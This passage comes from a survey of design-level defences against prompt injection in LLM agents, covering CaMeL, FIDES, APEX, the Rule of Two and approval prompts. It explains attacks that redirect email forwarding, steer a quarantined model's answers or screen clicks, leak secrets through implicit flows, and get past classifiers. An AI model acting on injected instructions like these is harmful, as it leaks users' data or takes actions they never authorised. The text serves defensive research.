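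*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such checks to a reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a component that checks every action a program takes. An attacker must not be able to alter the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to verify, so it can't be a language model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorised, which is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

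### Taking privileges away

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't read the user's mailbox or send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

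- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The last property includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or buy things. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window. Meta says an email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, running in a test environment without real data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta wants human supervision or some other reliable check.

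These rules are easy to understand, but they restrict what mainly makes an email assistant useful, which is reading mail from strangers and acting on it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much a strict rule of this kind reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Their simplest protected agent could no longer take most consequential actions once it had read untrusted data. It completed 20% of AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, compared with 93% for the same agent without the rule.

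### CaMeL and the email assistant

An agent can keep more of its privileges if the model that holds them never reads the untrusted text. In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model talks to the user and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's results go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

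Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, found a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

Their own system, CaMeL, keeps track of where each value came from. They introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. If a user asks the email assistant to summarise today's mail and forward anything about operations to a colleague, the privileged model might write this program:

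```
emails = get_todays_mail()
for email in emails:
    if ask_quarantined("Is this about operations?", email):
        forward(email, to=colleague)
show(ask_quarantined("Summarise these", emails))
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone has opened the mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the nine emails and attaches tags that record their source and who may read them.
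3. The quarantined model reads each email and answers yes or no. Its answers inherit the email's tags.
4. Before each call to forward an email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The colleague's address comes from the user's own contacts, so the call passes.
5. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the application shows it to the user.

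One of the nine emails asks the assistant to forward the day's mail to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads this email, and that model can't add a call to the program. The attacker could still get the hostile email forwarded to the colleague, or make the summary misleading.

If the user had asked the assistant to find the colleague's address in an email, the tag would show that the address came from an untrusted source. The interpreter would then block the call or ask the user.

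Schulhoff's post originally argued that CaMeL fails on this kind of request because it only decides in advance which permissions a task needs, so an agent allowed to both read and send mail could still leak the mailbox. In a note dated 10 February 2026, Schulhoff withdrew the criticism, writing that it mischaracterised the original CaMeL and that this type of attack doesn't work against it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

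*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means the privileged model alone decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. CaMeL achieves this by keeping untrusted text away from that model. Data-flow security means untrusted text can't corrupt the values those calls use. CaMeL relies on its policies for this.

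Together, these measures limit the assistant to the calls in its program, with values that the policies allow, whatever the emails contain. This holds only if the tags and policies are right, the interpreter has no bugs, and the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model reads it.

CaMeL's developers didn't prove the guarantee mathematically. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways its tracking can leak a secret. For example, a program might set a variable called "rich" to true, change it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and then email an outsider if it is still true. CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it, so when the balance is high, "rich" doesn't get the tag for secret data. The email goes out, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. An attacker can't insert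 this code directly, because the privileged model writes the program, but that model might accidentally write such code.

The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after an error. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the tracking doesn't cover the retry loop, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues built a language for agent programs and used the proof checker Lean to verify that it prevents leaks like these. Their theorem still allows a program to leak a little information by whether it finishes.

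### Results and cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Two injections succeeded, both of a kind that CaMeL doesn't claim to stop. In one, the user asked the agent to follow a document's instructions for paying a bill, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted a hostile hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo counts as a success for the attacker.

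CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL took significantly longer than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

For some kinds of work, the drop in completed tasks is larger than 7 points. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but both models completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs, about half as many as with the checks off. The 77% came from a different model and a wider range of tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

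Most of this loss of usefulness comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues paired each of the 16 banking tasks with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 pairs the attacker needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Writing the program first is normally enough to stop those attacks. Even in the other pairs, CaMeL without policy checks resisted 138 of 141 attempts on one model. A developer who can tolerate a few successful attacks could therefore drop the policy checks and keep most of the protection and much more of the usefulness.

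### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the same kind of separation, but its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES is based on information-flow control, which labels data by its source and uses ordinary code to enforce where the data may go.

Each piece of data has two labels. One is for integrity, and is either trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. The other label lists who may read the data. If the user and Alice may read one email, and the user and Bob may read another, then the readers of a summary of both are

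{user, Alice} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if it is based entirely on trusted data. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For instance, they can let a message's text come from a web search but still require its recipient to come from the user.

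When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable, so the planner can use it without reading it. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the data in a fixed format. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The planner only needs to know whether the email contains a request. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, which is hardly enough to carry an injected instruction.

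With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo that its policies were meant to prevent, while 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed on GPT-4o when not under attack. The last column shows how many tasks can't be planned without first looking at the data.

| Tasks | No protection | Simple agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Plan depends on data |
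|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Banking and chat tasks lose the most usefulness, and their plans also depend on the data most often. The travel result has another cause, which is that GPT-4o was bad at working with variables. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 instead raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Better models should therefore recover part of the lost usefulness, but they can't complete a task that the policies forbid.

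The security score was perfect partly because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company that deploys an agent doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every external action once the agent had read anything private.

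### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents for narrower jobs and describe six designs, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

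| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing from the data, though a hostile user can choose any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
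| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Change a value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

For example, suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, the agent reads the calendar and then emails the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. This is less harmful than stealing the user's mailbox, though it could still be serious if the boss acts on the message.

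Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application then deletes the request. The model writes the quote from the query's results alone, so the added text can't affect the price.

### When the text has to decide what happens next

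All of these designs have trouble with a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list". The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list, and other people may have written part of it. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such defences.

Garby and colleagues saw that a privileged model can itself write code that lets untrusted text control the agent. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. For this task, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, with a branch for each tool. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could use all of those tools, and two attacks succeeded this way.

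Their own agent can mark a piece of untrusted data as approved when the user's request calls for it. This let it complete about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policy checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both using the altered payment document. No label can prevent this attack, because the user did ask the agent to pay what the document said. As in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example of the colleague's new address, the agent needs another source to check the document against, such as the supplier's earlier bills.

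An agent can also produce harmful text without making a forbidden tool call, for example when an email leads the quarantined model to write a false summary. CaMeL's guarantee explicitly excludes this kind of harm. A design that only controls tool calls therefore gives little protection to a recruiter who relies on an agent's scores for job applications.

### Policies that someone has to write

For every tool, someone has to decide which sources it may use and where its results may go. Willison writes that anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", and that he has trouble with them himself despite two decades in application security. Forgetting a label can be as bad as writing a poor policy. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

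Another limitation is that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time and can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as that the agent must eventually finish something it has started (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that the developer must also describe the exact format of each tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it has seen any. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

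Other systems derive the policy from the user's request. *APEX* turns the request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each argument must come from, and APEX checks every outward action against it. APEX also replaces some pieces of outside text with random strings. If one of these strings appears in an outgoing message, the agent must have used text that the task didn't call for. No attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Deriving the policy this way spares the user from writing it, but a mistake in the contract can permit an attack or block honest work. APEX also doesn't protect a reply if the user has allowed its content to depend on an email that an attacker wrote.

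### Approval prompts

When a policy doesn't settle a case, most of these systems ask the user to decide. Meta's rule also relies on the user, although Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

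The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But the fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment is good evidence that people stop reading the prompts.

People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may have rejected many for reasons other than safety. Even so, a system like CaMeL could show users its whole program once, before it runs, which might work better than asking dozens of separate questions.

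Claude Code's auto mode instead sends each tool call to a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In an outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in this mode. That result is little evidence that the classifier helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. In a separate test by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

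Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which uses ordinary code to isolate the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic therefore chose a classifier that makes some mistakes as the default for a widely used product, and left the stricter sandbox to users willing to set it up.

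### Agents that work through a screen

An agent that clicks and types on a computer normally looks at the screen after every step, which makes it hard to keep untrusted text away from the planner. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the answers determine which branch runs. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

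The researchers report that their agent retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, counting the best of five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, theirs solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first.

An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can still steer the program into the wrong branch. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. A policy can list who may receive email, but clicks are harder to restrict because clicking the same position on the screen might cancel an order or confirm it. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first model's reading of the screen, but attackers could get past both defenses.

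*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar attack on this system, in which a user asks the agent to upvote a forum post. The program correctly requests the position of that post's "upvote" button, but a false notice on the page is designed to make the quarantined model return the position of another post's "downvote" button, without changing the program.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a planner that receives a partly masked view of the screen. The planner holds the hidden text in variables and receives a label showing whether a result is trusted, much as in FIDES. This lets it react to what happens on the screen without a complete plan.

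### What is left to test

Researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and training also looked strong in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues let the attackers adapt. Narisetty's group ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make the rule-writing model loosen its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time.

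This is weak evidence, because the agent was a small model and the researchers wrote only one kind of adaptive attack. They also work for a company building defences of this kind. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks instead of 45% and made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. *AutoDojo* adds some support from a stronger attacker. Its generated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, on nearly every model tested.

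When ordinary code limits what the agent can do, a tester can check the design without finding the wording that fools the model. The tester can assume that the attacker controls the quarantined model completely, then give the program the worst possible values and check what it does. With nine emails, the assistant's program receives nine yes-or-no answers, which have only 2^9 = 512 combinations, and the mail goes only to the colleague in all of them.

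The summary is harder to check because it can contain any text. An injection could leak private data by putting it in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their standard set-up, which is safe only if the application doesn't load anything the answers link to. A programmer can check this with ordinary software tests.

Testers also have to look for tools that bypass the interpreter, sources with the wrong label, and gaps in the policies. A developer can list the tools, sources and policies, and can check the code that connects them with methods such as fuzzing and formal proof. These checks don't show whether the privileged model has interpreted the request correctly. The model can write a careless program even without an attack, as it did when its program used the contents of a file to decide which of the bank's tools to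 call.
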